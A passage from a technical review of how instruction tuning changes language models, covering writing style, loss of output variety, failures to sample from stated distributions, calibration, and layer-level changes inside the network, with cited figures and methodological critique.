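| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in speech | Integrated, as in edited prose |

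### Continuing a human text

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (*Do LLMs write like humans?*, 2024) compared models' writing with human writing on 66 of Biber's features, one at a time. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which ranged from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They had each model continue the first passage, then compared the continuation with the human author's second passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and tuned "Instruct" versions of Meta's Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

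The tuned models used present participial clauses ("The dog ran off, barking at the gate") at two to five times the human rate, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates. A simple classifier that adds up the features could distinguish a base model's text from a human's about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the tuned models. A more flexible classifier, which can use combinations of features, did much better on the base models too, so their text also differs from human text, but less obviously. Model size made little difference to style.

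Instruction tuning also changed vocabulary. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama used "unease" 63 times as often as people did and "palpable" 47 times as often, while GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often. Base models also overused some words, but for a different reason. The smaller one used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times. The words the tuned models overused recurred across texts, and even across models from different companies.

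These results have two limitations. The researchers kept only the 8,290 texts for which every model gave a usable answer, so nearly a third of the sample is missing. Llama 3 Instruct had also been through preference tuning, so its style may not come from supervised tuning.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used a similar design on 500 English texts, but scored them on Biber's dimensions. For each dimension $d$, it computes

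$$b_d = \frac{\text{average of (human score} - \text{model score)}}{\mathrm{SE}_d},$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_d$ is the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. This allows for the fact that human authors drift too. On the first dimension, the second parts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. The overall score is the length of the vector of all the $b_d$, so a lower score means a closer match.

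The base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched human style best, and its shift was about as large as the one between the two parts of the human texts. OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on the third dimension, where most models moved strongly towards explicit reference. Most models also became more informational and less abstract. These shifts fit the feature counts of Reinhart and colleagues. In Biber's scheme, nominalizations and paired phrases ("research and development") indicate explicit reference, and GPT-4o used both about twice as often as people did. Passives indicate abstract text, and GPT-4o used passives without a named agent about half as often as people did.

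The tuned Llama 405B imitated some texts reasonably well and failed completely on others. The failures had nearly identical scores whatever the original was like, and the model's average combines them with the reasonable imitations.

The researchers repeated the analysis in Czech, with 676 texts and a Czech model of eight dimensions based on 137 features. The best Czech score was close to 40, and the worst scores in English were barely higher. Scores are measured in standard errors, which shrink as the number of texts grows. With 676 texts, 40 standard errors is about one and a half standard deviations of the ordinary difference between two parts of a human text. The Czech results provide almost no evidence about tuning, because neither version of Llama produced usable Czech and davinci-002 often wrote nonsense.

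### Writing an essay on request

Results from studies that ask for essays are less consistent. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) gave 13 models the same 15 requests, such as one for a detailed analysis of remote work, and collected 1,000 outputs from each model. A program counted 24 features and compared their rates with those in large pretraining corpora. On average, the models used numbered lists at 19 times the corpus rate, bullet points at 31 times and headers at 169 times. They used semicolons at 3% of the corpus rate.

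Four base models had a tuned counterpart in the study. The table gives each model's ratio to the corpus, averaged over the 24 features.

| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

Since none of the differences is statistically significant, Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not cause the "AI voice". This does not follow. Three of the four averages more than doubled, and a thirteenfold rise with a p-value of 0.26 mainly shows that the test has little power. (The Mistral pair also combines two different versions of the model.)

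The averages are noisy because one or two features dominate them. Headers alone account for 87 of the tuned OLMo's 104.6 points. That figure is so high because Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with Dolma, where the program found about 800 times fewer headers than in the Pile, the corpus used for the other models. Measured against the Pile, the tuned OLMo's header rate would be about 2.6 times the baseline instead of about 2,100 times. Without this model, the average header ratio falls from 169 to about 8.

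The choice of corpus also explains why base models score high. Essays contain more headings and concluding phrases than web text in general, so a model that writes ordinary essays will have ratios well above 1. Base Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as the Pile does, and this one ratio accounts for more than half of the model's average. The model may have used the phrase so often because it was asked for an essay, or because it learned the phrase from chatbot text in its pretraining data.

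In a small test in Freeburg (2026), *The Last Fingerprint*, however, instruction tuning appeared to reduce Markdown formatting. Base Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version each wrote essays on ten topics. The base model produced 4 em dashes and 28 pieces of formatting in 8,186 words (3.4 pieces per 1,000 words), and the tuned model produced no em dashes and 5 pieces of formatting in 9,241 words (0.5 per 1,000). But in a separate run with ten essays, the same tuned model produced 1.9 pieces per 1,000 words, so the test is too small to establish the size of the change.

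The direction may still be right for this model, since Llama 3.1 8B was also the only pair in Mahapatra's study whose average fell. The two results don't conflict, because tuning evidently doesn't affect every model's formatting in the same way. Among twelve tuned models that Freeburg tested, em dashes ranged from none in Meta's models to 10.6 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1. Eight human-written essays averaged 3.2 per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.3 to 17.

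### The effect of the prompt

A base model that continues a human passage can imitate the author's style, while a tuned model is usually asked to write. Some of the measured difference in style could therefore come from the prompt instead of the training.

Reinhart and colleagues gave all their models the same human passages, which controlled for topic and genre. The tuned models still tended to treat the task as a request. Some outputs began by announcing a continuation, so the smaller tuned Llama used the word "continuation" 52 times as often as people did.

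The prompts for base and tuned models differed more clearly in the English and Czech benchmark (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025, *AI Brown and AI Koditex*). Base models received only the human passage. Tuned models also received an instruction to continue in the same style for at least five thousand words, because without one they tended to summarise the passage or answer questions in it.

When the researchers behind the benchmark replaced the short instruction for GPT-3.5 Turbo with ChatGPT's long standard one, the model's style moved closer to GPT-4's than to its own style under the short instruction. The weights were the same, so the prompt alone caused the shift. The benchmark also includes a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that accepts bare text. Milička and colleagues identify this version as instruction-tuned, though the benchmark groups it with base models in places. Given only the human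 passage, it matched human style very well with ordinary random sampling but came second to last with deterministic sampling. A tuned model can therefore keep much of its ability to imitate a text, at least when it is given bare text instead of a chat request.

Mahapatra gave base and tuned models the same requests, which removed differences in prompt wording. But a base model may continue an essay question with more questions, in which case the comparison is no longer between two essays. A better experiment would run both models on bare passages and on requests to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of tuning.

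*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) compared models in more closely matched contexts. The study used eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models and 707 human conversations in which each model replaced one speaker from the sixth turn on. This gave 1,901 positions at which every model answered the same human turn. A parser identified the grammatical rules used in each turn, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and the study recorded which rules from the human turn reappeared in the reply.

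In all eight pairs, the tuned model repeated more of the grammar rules in the user's message than the base model did. For Llama 3.2 1B, the share rose from 16.3% to 25.7%. Tuned replies also shared more rules with unrelated turns from other conversations, because they contained more kinds of structure and so had more chances to match. Among replies with the same number of rules, the odds of repeating a given rule were about 40% lower after tuning. Users see more overlap in tuned replies, but closer imitation of their grammar does not explain it.

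### How far style follows the tuning data

A tuned model should write in the style of its training responses, and the spread of stock phrases is consistent with this. Milička and colleagues found "a testament to the" 163 times per million words of English model output and never in the matching human corpus. The phrase was rare or absent in base models but common in tuned models from several companies. They suggest that it spread because developers train their models on the outputs of one another's models.

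Em dash use also seems to depend on developers' choices. GPT-4.1 wrote 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, and OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 wrote 1.4. But both models are finished products, so the counts can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

An experiment in *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) changed only the tuning responses. The researchers paired instructions from LIMA with three sets of answers: the human originals, rewrites by a chat model that kept the human content, and the chat model's own answers. They tuned Llama 3 8B on each set and had another model compare the tuned models' responses with GPT-4's. For programming, they tuned CodeLlama 7B in the same way but scored the code by running it. The table shows the results for two of the chat models.

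| Tuning responses | Win rate, general questions | Code correct at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.9% | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5 rewrites | 3.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5's own answers | 5.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B rewrites | 3.8% | 26.6% |
| Llama 2 13B's own answers | 6.2% | 26.4% |

The GPT-3.5 rewrites had about the same rated quality as the human answers, yet they nearly doubled the win rate. Li and colleagues attribute this to consistency. Many people wrote the human answers in different styles, while a chat model always writes in much the same way, which may make its responses easier to learn from. The gain on code supports this explanation, because code is scored by running it, so a preference for a particular writing style can't account for the gain.

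The last row suggests that the judge's preferences also affect the win rate. Llama 2 13B's own answers were rated less helpful and less correct than the human ones. Training on them more than tripled the win rate but did not improve the code. The two tasks used different base models and data, and the drop in quality was larger for code, so this is only suggestive. Still, it is what we would expect if a model can win comparisons by sounding like a chatbot.

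### Removing style from judged quality

Judges tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted responses. Since tuning changes both length and formatting, a higher win rate may reflect those changes rather than better content. Two common corrections estimate the effect of style on the judgments and subtract it.

The *length-controlled win rate*, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, starts from a statistical model of the judge. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response to prompt $x$ is

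$$\sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + \psi_x\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}.$$

$\theta$ is the overall difference in quality between the tested model and the reference model, $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between their responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\psi_x$ allows for some prompts suiting one model better. After fitting the formula to the judge's decisions, the program sets $\Delta_x$ to zero and averages over the prompts. If two models are equally good, $\theta$ and $\psi_x$ are zero. If $\phi$ is 1 and one model's responses are always longer by $s$, that model wins about 68% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

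Style-controlled rankings extend this to layout. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous responses, ranks models by strengths $\beta$, chosen so that $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$ predicts how often model A beats model B. The style-controlled version adds terms for the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k x_k\Big).$$

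Each $x_k$ is one of these differences, and $\gamma_k$ is its estimated effect on the vote. The ranking then uses only the $\beta$ values.

Both methods correct only for the features they measure. The win rates in Li and colleagues' experiment were already length-controlled, so length alone is unlikely to explain them, but tone, word choice and layout could still have influenced the judge. The corrections can also remove too much. A response may be longer because it covers a case that the shorter one missed, and a numbered list may make instructions easier to follow. If better answers tend to be longer for such reasons, the formula treats part of their quality as an effect of length. Neither correction checks whether an answer is right, and a model tuned on LIMA can be preferred for its style even if it does poorly at mathematics.

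## Loss of variety and of the ability to sample

A base model asked for a short story 16 times will usually produce quite different stories. A tuned model is more likely to produce variations on two or three. Researchers often call this a loss of diversity, but they use "diversity" for three properties that can change separately.

*Variety* is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. *Faithfulness to a distribution* is how closely the frequencies of those answers match a given set of probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

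Suppose a prompt asks for "A" with probability 0.7 and "B" with probability 0.3. A model that always replies "A" has no variety and does not follow the instruction. A model that gives each reply half the time does not follow it either, although its replies are more varied than the prompt asked for. Calibration is a separate property, and measuring it requires questions with right answers. If a model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers and about 70 of them are right, it is well calibrated. Low variety is not a fault in itself, since a good model should give the same answer every time it is asked for the capital of France.

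### Measures of variety and sampling error

If a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy of its answers is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is an effective number of answers. It is 4 when four answers are equally likely, and about 1.2 when one answer has probability 0.97 and the other three have probability 0.01 each.

This calculation treats every difference in wording as a different answer. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, allows for partial similarity. A program compares every pair of $n$ answers, puts the similarities into an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which add up to one. The score is

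$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so they count as about 1.4 answers. The score does not measure the quality of the answers, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure that does.

The *branching factor* applies the same idea to tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it for a prompt $x$ and responses $Y$ of $N$ tokens as

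$$B = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N} H(Y \mid x)\Big),$$

which is the effective number of next tokens the model chooses between at an average step. Even a low branching factor allows many different texts. With $B = 1.2$, a 100-token response has the same entropy as a choice among $1.2^{100}$, or about 80 million, equally likely texts, though many of them may say the same thing.

For faithfulness, a common measure is the *total variation distance* between the observed frequencies $P$ and the target probabilities $Q$:

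$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

The distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The model that always replies "A" to the 70/30 request has a distance of $\frac{1}{2}(|1 - 0.7| + |0 - 0.3|) = 0.3$, and the model that splits its replies evenly has a distance of 0.2.

### Fewer choices at each token

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on several tasks, including news writing, story writing and multiple-choice questions, with 50 samples per prompt. The chat models' branching factor was typically two to five times lower than the base models'. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. Lin and colleagues had also found that token distributions shifted most there.

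Some of the narrowing occurs without tuning, since the branching factor usually fell over the course of a response in base models too. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. This happened in both base and tuned models, so a text seems to limit its own continuation as it grows.

The gap also depends on the task and the sampling settings. On science and mathematics questions, at a lower sampling temperature (which favours the most probable tokens), the branching factor of Llama 3 70B was 1.31 as a base model and 1.28 as a chat model. But with the most random sampling settings, the base model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the chat model's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. A more concentrated distribution makes random sampling less likely to pick a bad token.

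Llama's chat models have also been through preference tuning. To separate the effects of the two stages, Yang and colleagues gave story-writing prompts to models with published intermediate checkpoints. Supervised tuning lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42.3%, and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised tuning. In a separate open pipeline, supervised tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference tuning lowered it slightly further, to 2.17. Supervised tuning can therefore narrow a model's choices by itself, but its share of the total reduction varies even between two sizes of the same model.

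Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's predictions are already narrow. To test this, they repeated the procedure from *Nudging*, in which a small chat model inserts words into a large base model's responses. The large model's branching factor dropped quickly. This supports the idea, although some of the drop may come from the procedure itself, which replaced the base model's choices where they were most spread out.

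### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety across 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Three training routes start from the same base model. The Think route produces a reasoning model, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. Both go through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

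The researchers used 15 tasks, covering summaries, programming, mathematics, instruction following, stories and questions about values. They usually took 500 prompts per task, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. For their main measure, they turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and defined diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

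| Route | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's supervised tuning starts from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. This second round of tuning raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, which leaves the 38% loss reported for Instruct. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much diversity the base model would have lost if it had been tuned directly on the Instruct data.

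Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The Think data consist of about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If the teachers answer in a narrow range of ways, a model tuned on their answers will too. The Instruct data come from a broader mix of sources, which would explain why some variety returned. On this account, DPO removed more variety from Instruct because Instruct had more left. In Think, the better and worse responses in each training pair were both already close to the model's usual answer, so learning to prefer the better one changed little.

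Writing out its reasoning could have made Think give the same answer each time. The researchers tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on a set of geometry problems, but variety did not recover, apart from small increases on stories and IFEval. The narrowing is therefore in the weights and does not depend on the model writing out its reasoning.

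The evidence that the number of teachers matters is weaker. The Think and Instruct data also differ in format and content, and the two rounds of tuning started from different checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues name GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as the teachers for Instruct. These three models come from one company and are not obviously more varied than QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. A direct test would tune one base model several times on the same prompts, changing only the number of teacher models that generated the responses.

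Variety fell more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20 for Think, while a length-corrected count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Judged by wording alone, the stories would have seemed more varied.

### Whether the lost variety was useful

A model can lose variety by giving fewer bad answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains much of the loss on open-ended questions. They also argue that tuned models combine in one response content that base models spread over several. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 short questions about disputed matters, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's Ark, and on 50 open-ended questions from LIMA.

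They first confirmed that the tuned model's answers were more alike. For each question they sampled five responses and measured each pair's overlap by dividing the number of word stems in both responses by the number in either. Average overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the disputed questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the LIMA questions. The tuned responses were about eleven times as long on the first set and nearly four times as long on the second. Length may account for some of the extra overlap, because two long texts are likely to share more common words.

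The researchers then looked for useful content the tuned model had left out. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base response was and how fully a tuned response covered its information. Base responses with a lot of uncovered content were mostly unhelpful. Some were irrelevant, and one was a fragment of structured data. Helpful base responses mostly contained information the tuned response also gave.

On the disputed questions, the base model usually answered either yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. Five base responses might contain three of "yes" and two of "no", and five tuned responses might all explain the case for each. Variety between responses falls in this example, but each response covers more views. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from *distributional pluralism*, where different views appear in different samples, to *Overton pluralism*, where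 one response covers the range of reasonable views. (In a second experiment, they prompted the base model to produce answers much like the tuned model's.)

This is a good explanation for questions that call for a survey of opinions, but the evidence is incomplete. A judge may rate a base response as unhelpful because it is badly written, even if it contains an idea the tuned model never mentions. The chat model had also undergone preference tuning, which may account for some of the change.

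Comparing only correct answers can distinguish a real loss of diversity from the removal of errors. Karouzos and colleagues did this on six tasks that a program can check. On IFEval, 83% of the drop in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another. Removing errors therefore explains most of the drop on the two programming tests, but less than half of it on IFEval and mathematics.

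A tuned model's diversity score can fall because some views have disappeared or because each response combines several views. Two long responses that both present every side of a question have almost the same meaning, so they lower the score even if no view has disappeared. Counting only correct answers does not test for this. The Think model lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts on which people's values differ, and either explanation could account for the loss. To decide between them, researchers could list the separate useful points in equal amounts of text from each model, for example ten short base responses and one long tuned response. They could then check whether any of the base model's points are still missing after many more samples from the tuned model.

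Stories are a clearer case because one story can't contain all the others. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different stories, of 6.9, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. However, a judge model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the base model's extra variety may have come from incoherent stories, which the comparison did not filter out.

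### Drawing from a stated distribution

A model asked for a single random choice cannot combine several answers into one, and the target distribution is known exactly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

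Given the 70/30 split between "A" and "B", GPT-4o replied "A" all 200 times. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, it replied "B" every time. The instruction affected only which option the model always chose.

Raising the sampling temperature can't fix this. The log-probabilities of "A" and "B" differed by 14.75, while a 70/30 split requires a difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Temperature divides the difference, so the model would need a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

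Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions to find out whether tuning is responsible. The five targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 split, a uniform choice among five numbers, and two uneven distributions over five numbers. The table gives the average total variation distance, with 200 draws per target. Even a perfect sampler would average about 0.04, because 200 random draws rarely match the target exactly.

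| Model family | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models also sampled poorly, and all three had errors of at least 0.30 on both uneven five-number targets. The average error was higher after tuning in all three families, and a second set of runs gave the same ordering. However, the tuned Llama did better than its base version on the 70/30 split, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.15. The tuned Mistral had only supervised tuning, according to its developer's public description, so the increase in error does not require preference tuning.

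The error grew at every stage of OLMo-2's post-training, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Supervised tuning accounts for about two fifths of the total rise. Each stage began with the previous stage's weights, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do if applied directly to a base model.

Any long period of further training might damage sampling, so the researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model as the tuned Qwen but continues pretraining on trillions of tokens that are not instruction data. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, so further training does not in itself damage sampling. But instruction data differ from this extra pretraining data in both content and format, and the control does not show which difference causes the damage.

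The prompts were another difference between the base and tuned models. The base models saw three sample questions with answers, while the tuned models received only the question, in their chat template. Jang and colleagues removed this difference by using the base-style prompt throughout and changing only the weights. They computed

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}),$$

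so that $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ the tuned model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ a model with a quarter more of the same change. The table shows the average error at each setting.

| Tuning step | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to supervised tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to final tuned model | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

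The OLMo-2 row isolates the effect of supervised tuning most clearly in the study, because the prompt was the same and there was no preference tuning. The error rose by about a third. For Qwen, the tuned model's error was 0.459 with the base-style prompt and 0.540 in its chat template, so the prompt explains perhaps a quarter of the original gap and the change in weights explains the rest. All these comparisons used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the effect may be larger or smaller in bigger models.

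### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to describe the five target distributions in a single response, either as a list of 20 sample draws or as a set of probabilities. Both methods gave an average error of 0.03. Drawing one answer per call gave an error of 0.52, and seven attempts to improve the prompt never brought it below 0.43.

In one of these attempts, the model was told to pick a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer, which for the 70/30 target means "A" if $u$ is below 0.7. This procedure works if $u$ is uniform, but the model did not pick $u$ uniformly. In 200 calls, $u$ always lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer should have been "A" every time. The error stayed at 0.30, the same as for a model that always replies "A".

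The low errors for description are weak evidence of ability, because the prompt states the target probabilities and a model can copy them. Writing a list of 20 draws is a little harder, but the model can see the earlier items as it writes and keep the counts in proportion. It can't do this when each draw is a separate call, because it doesn't see the earlier draws.

Survey data provide a harder test because the prompt does not contain the answer. Some researchers use language models in place of human respondents, giving the model a short description of a person and asking it a survey question. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, using 100 personas for each. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o estimated the whole population's answers in a single call. In a separate test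 with 50 repeated calls, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time, although real people who share a description would often disagree.

Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the persona method's error from 0.46 to 0.36. Varying the prompt can therefore produce answers that repeating the same prompt does not.

The ability to describe a distribution also exists before tuning. Base Llama-3.1-8B wrote lists of 20 draws with errors from 0.01 to 0.17 on the five targets, and the tuned version had errors from 0.02 to 0.10. Tuning made separate draws much less accurate but the lists slightly more accurate on average, so on these tasks the model kept its information about the distribution but became worse at using it to make one draw at a time.

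### Confidence and correctness

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins according to the model's confidence. With $N$ answers in total and $|B_m|$ of them in bin $m$, the *expected calibration error* is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right and conf is the average confidence. A bin of answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, has a gap of 0.20.

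The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a sample of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made the match much worse. The report did not separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports the same pattern in six newer pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. With the same plain prompt, the average calibration error on MMLU was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned models. Adding the chat template raised the tuned models' error to 0.22. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore came from the change in weights, although accuracy improved. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than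 when it presented it as the user's.

These are released chat models, which combine several stages of training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) separated the stages for one Mistral 7B model. They sampled 50 answers to each open question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, a loss of variety directly raises confidence, which makes the model overconfident unless its accuracy also rises. The base model and the version with only supervised tuning were better calibrated than the version with DPO.

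Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss function. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% reduces its next-token loss. Pretraining and supervised tuning both use this loss, so they should correct this overconfidence if the model can learn to recognise such questions. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning optimise other objectives, which do not necessarily penalise overconfidence.

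But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that supervised tuning also makes models overconfident on MMLU. Label smoothing, which trains the model to assign a little probability to tokens other than the one in the training response, reduced the overconfidence with almost no effect on accuracy. The two findings are compatible because the argument from the loss function applies only to questions like those in the training data. A model tuned on general requests can be well calibrated on similar requests and still be overconfident on an exam such as MMLU.

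## Changes inside the network

The measurements so far are all of model outputs. Researchers have also compared the internals of base and tuned models to find out how tuning changes those outputs.

A language model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in its text. These vectors, called the model's *activations*, pass through a few dozen layers, and each layer adds something to them. Within each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and then a *feed-forward* part transforms each token's vector separately. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads in total.

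Ordinary tuning changes the weights but not the number of heads or layers. It can give an existing head a new function, or strengthen or weaken the function it already had. Most of the comparisons below fit the second description better, but researchers have examined only a few tasks.

### Which layers change

Instruction tuning changes the weights very little. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average difference of under 2% between the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and those of its Instruct version. Such small changes can still have a large effect, because each activation is a sum of thousands of weighted terms, and many tiny changes in the same direction can add up.

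*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, a 2023 paper by Xuansheng Wu and others, is an early account of what the changes do. It argues that tuning makes attention heads respond more strongly to instruction words and rotates the representations in the feed-forward layers towards the kinds of task users ask for. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) summarise the paper as placing most of the change in the lower and middle layers.

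Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the largest changes in the final layers instead. They compared Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that had only supervised tuning, so preference tuning cannot explain their results. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses a table for each model showing how similar its vectors are for every pair of texts. It is the cosine similarity between the two tables after centring, so it is 1 if both models arrange the texts in the same way. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer.

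The average activation also moved by less than 1 unit in most layers but by more than 12 in the last one. This is partly because activations in both models grow much larger in roughly the last fifth of the layers. CKA, which does not depend on scale, showed only a modest change even in the final layer.

Each layer works from the output of earlier layers, so a large difference in a late layer does not show that tuning changed that layer's weights the most. To check the weights, Zhao and colleagues ran their own fine-tuning of the models on a separate dataset and measured how far the attention weights moved. In OLMo 2 13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last. This supports their account, but it comes from a different round of tuning and leaves out the feed-forward weights. The 2023 paper and this one also measured different things, so their differing findings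 about layers may not conflict.

The layers that change most during ordinary tuning are not necessarily the best ones to tune, and a layer that changes little can still be a good choice. Zhao and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and restricted those matrices to one part of the network at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% with the matrices in the second fifth of its layers and 28% with them in every layer. Restricting them to the last fifth worked badly. OLMo 2 1B scored 13.5% with that restriction and 19% with the matrices in every layer. The best choice of layers differed between models, and the gain was only about 3 points on the two largest, so exactly which layers are best to tune is uncertain.

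The researchers also swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, replacing the first or last fifth of OLMo 2 13B lowered the score by 0.1 or 0.2 points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to show which layers matter, but they show that the two models' layers are close to interchangeable on this kind of test.

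### Features that only the chat model seems to have

A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. Interpretability researchers therefore often use a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Ideally each direction, or *feature*, corresponds to one concept. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and others introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models at once. Apart from a constant, it approximates their activations on a text $x$ as

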